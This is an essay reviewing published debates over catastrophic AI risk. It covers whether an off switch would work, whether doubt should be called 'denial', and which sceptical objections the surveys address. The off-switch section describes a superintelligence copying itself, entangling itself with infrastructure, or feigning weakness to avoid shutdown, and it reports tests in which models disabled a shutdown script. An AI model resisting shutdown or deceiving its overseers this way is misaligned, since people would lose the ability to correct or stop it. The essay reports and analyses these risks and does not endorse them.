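*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for controlling AI, gives a reason why people might not want to use an off switch. As companies and governments hand over more work and more decisions to machines, the machines become harder to replace, even if they stop obeying. This can happen without the machines resisting or even knowing that they have a switch.

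Alexander's FAQ makes a related point about locking a superintelligence in a cave without an internet connection. It might be safe there but would be useless. If people asked it for a cancer drug and injected the result into millions of patients, it would no longer be isolated. Meanwhile, another team could build a second machine. An off switch has both problems, since keeping the machine off prevents it from doing what people built it to do and doesn't stop other teams from building their own.

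By 2019 the usual answer to the objection that people could switch the machine off was that it would stop them, as in Russell's example of the coffee robot. Russell compared switching off a superintelligence to beating the Go program AlphaGo just by putting stones on the right squares. The comparison shows how hard it is to outplan a better planner, but it assumes that the machine can affect its own switch, which AlphaGo can't do however well it plays Go.

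Yampolskiy answered briefly in 2021 that computer viruses are already a kind of very weak malevolent AI, and that nobody can simply turn them off. Unlike Russell's example, his includes a way for a program to survive, which is to have copies on many computers whose owners don't know about them. But a virus is small enough to hide on an ordinary computer. A superintelligence might need a data centre, whose owners would be more likely to notice it and could cut the power.

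In 2023 Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy gave more attention to whether people would notice the danger. They quote the journalist Kelsey Piper, who argued that a clever AI would predict that people would turn it off if it made them nervous, so it would try to reassure them or pretend to be less capable than it was. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn applied to the off switch. If the machine can also copy itself, people may not know when to act until it is too late.

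Swoboda and colleagues treat the off switch as the last of several checkpoints at which people could intervene. Earlier ones include deciding whether to build a superintelligence, keeping control of the resources it needs, and refusing it access to weapons. They think a superintelligence, once built, could get around the remaining checkpoints. It could make backups, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that a shutdown would do great damage. They are more hopeful about not building one, which Pinker also recommended, but companies would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance and cooperate. Discouragingly, no leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023, though companies might respond differently to a system that clearly frightened them.

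Their case against the later checkpoints depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence. If a machine is much better than people at nearly everything, it would probably be better at avoiding shutdown too. But unless takeoff is very fast, people will first have machines that are only somewhat better than humans at some things. An off switch is most likely to work at that stage, and could work many times, but people may see little reason to use it then. In tests by Schlatter and colleagues, models sometimes disabled a shutdown script, but none escaped from the experimenters.

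### Whether doubt is denial

Yampolskiy defines "AI risk denial" as dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus, a definition he borrowed from discussions of climate change. He reserves the term mainly for people who see no risk even in existing systems. He says "skepticism" is a fairer word for doubts about superintelligence, because the evidence is weaker and no superintelligent machine exists to test. The distinction is sensible, but he does not keep to it. He also calls the risk from uncontrolled AI undeniable, and writes that an intelligent person could hardly study the best work on it and remain unconvinced.

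Yampolskiy treats agreement among AI safety researchers as evidence, but not agreement among AI researchers. The comparison with climate change depends on a consensus, and he finds one among safety researchers and the thousands of people who have signed open letters. But when critics object that most AI researchers are not worried, he answers that scientists don't settle facts by voting, and that 2 + 2 would not equal 5 even if every mathematician believed it.

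Yampolskiy could defend this by saying that safety researchers are the relevant experts, as oncologists are on cancer. However, many people go into AI safety because they already think AI is dangerous, so their agreement partly reflects who chooses the field. Climate scientists can also point to measurements that anyone can check. Yampolskiy is also inconsistent about credentials. He discounts the opinions of web developers such as Cegłowski and psychologists such as Pinker, but says that safety researchers don't need to write code to understand the risk.

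Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy assume more openly that the objections are wrong. They describe sceptics as more measured than denialists, but classify all the objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which leaves no category for an objection that might be right. Russell also called the responses he had met forms of denial. The word is less of a problem in his article because he quotes Kelly and Brooks by name and gives reasons for rejecting their arguments, which readers can judge.

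Both sides insulted each other. Yampolskiy collected insults that critics had used for people worried about AI, including "AI weenies" and "fearmongers". He also admitted his own bias, saying he would benefit if the field of AI safety flourished and, as a human being, if AI did not exterminate him.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) had compared AI risk with climate change more carefully in 2018. In GCRI's *October Newsletter*, he observed that highly profitable industries largely drive both risks, but that researchers had hardly studied debates over AI, though they had studied those over global warming in great detail.

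Baum published two papers on the subject that year. The first distinguishes intellectual scepticism, which aims at a better understanding, from politicised scepticism, which serves other ends. His main example of the second kind was the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s spread doubt about the link between smoking and cancer to avoid regulation. Baum wrote that AI companies might do the same, but he found only hints of politicised scepticism about superintelligence, such as AI researchers protecting their field's reputation and funding. Of 45 projects trying to build artificial general intelligence, only two dismissed concerns about its risks. Baum took no side on whether the sceptics were right.

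His distinction is more useful than the word "denial" because it allows for sincere doubt. It doesn't show whether a doubt is justified, since a company with a selfish motive may be right. Companies may also have motives other than the one Baum feared. He expected them to play down the danger if they politicised the issue, whereas Hanna and Bender later accused them of benefiting from talk of extinction.

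The second paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (Baum 2018), proposed remedies. It drew on psychologists' findings that misinformation is hard to correct once people believe it, and Baum explained in the *October Newsletter* that he therefore put prevention first. According to Yampolskiy's summary, Baum suggested educating prominent commentators, damaging the reputations of people who spread misinformation, and even using legal requirements. For people already misled, he suggested explaining the error and avoiding polarising associations. He also recommended warning people in advance about misinformation they were likely to meet.

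Someone has to decide what counts as misinformation. That is easy when a journalist misreports a survey, as Ronald Bailey did, or says that Bostrom predicted an army of killer robots. It is much harder when someone claims that a superintelligence would be safe, because nobody has established whether it would be. Penalising that claim, by law or by reputation, could suppress the intellectual scepticism that Baum wanted to protect.

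### Weak versions and missing objections

Some of these lists answer objections that are easy to refute. Russell includes the argument that calculators are better than people at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. He says he had read or heard dozens of arguments of this quality, so it was fair to include them, but refuting them tells a reader little about the better ones. Swoboda and colleagues chose arguments because they were popular. Three months later, Narayanan and Kapoor published a stronger case for human control, which rests on the many decisions people make when they deploy AI rather than on a last-minute shutdown.

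The table shows what five of the lists do with six objections. Russell's column refers to his article.

| Objection | Russell | Yampolskiy | Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy | Grace | Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can switch it off | Answered | Answered | Answered | No entry | Examined |
| It is too far off | Answered | Answered | Answered | No entry | No entry |
| Intelligence is not one quantity | Answered | Left for later | Answered | No entry | No entry |
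| Intelligence may not bring power | No entry | Dismissed by name | Answered | Raised as a gap | No entry |
| Present harms matter more | No entry | Stated, no reply | Answered | No entry | Examined |
| A dangerous machine must be conscious | No entry | Answered | Answered | No entry | No entry |

"Dismissed by name" refers to Cegłowski's arguments about the cat and the emus. Yampolskiy lists these, along with the lazy roommate and Slavic pessimism, among arguments too weak to be worth describing, and refers readers to other people's replies. But Gray had largely agreed with Slavic pessimism, and the cat and the emus are comic versions of an objection that Davis illustrated with an elephant and that Grace also takes seriously.

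Yampolskiy handles the charge about tiny probabilities worst of all. He argues that sceptics who give superintelligence a very small chance should still worry, because that chance must be multiplied by the infinite value of the universe. Dylan Matthews ridiculed this reasoning. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy repeat it, conceding in a note that the comparison with Pascal's wager is arguable. Bengio at least includes the comparison among the objections he answers.

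Yampolskiy answers the objection from common sense in one sentence, saying that a machine could be a powerful optimiser without sharing humanity's goals. This restates the orthogonality thesis but does not address Mitchell's view that general intelligence and goals develop together.

Some of the best criticisms of Bostrom do not appear in the lists by Yampolskiy, Grace or Swoboda and colleagues. Thorn asked how a machine would know what counts as evidence, and Pacific Standard's critic asked how anyone could check a superintelligence's estimate of what people would want if they were wiser. Neither question fits well in a list of reasons not to worry, because both suggest that even a machine with well-chosen goals might be unsafe, or that people might be unable to tell whether it was safe.
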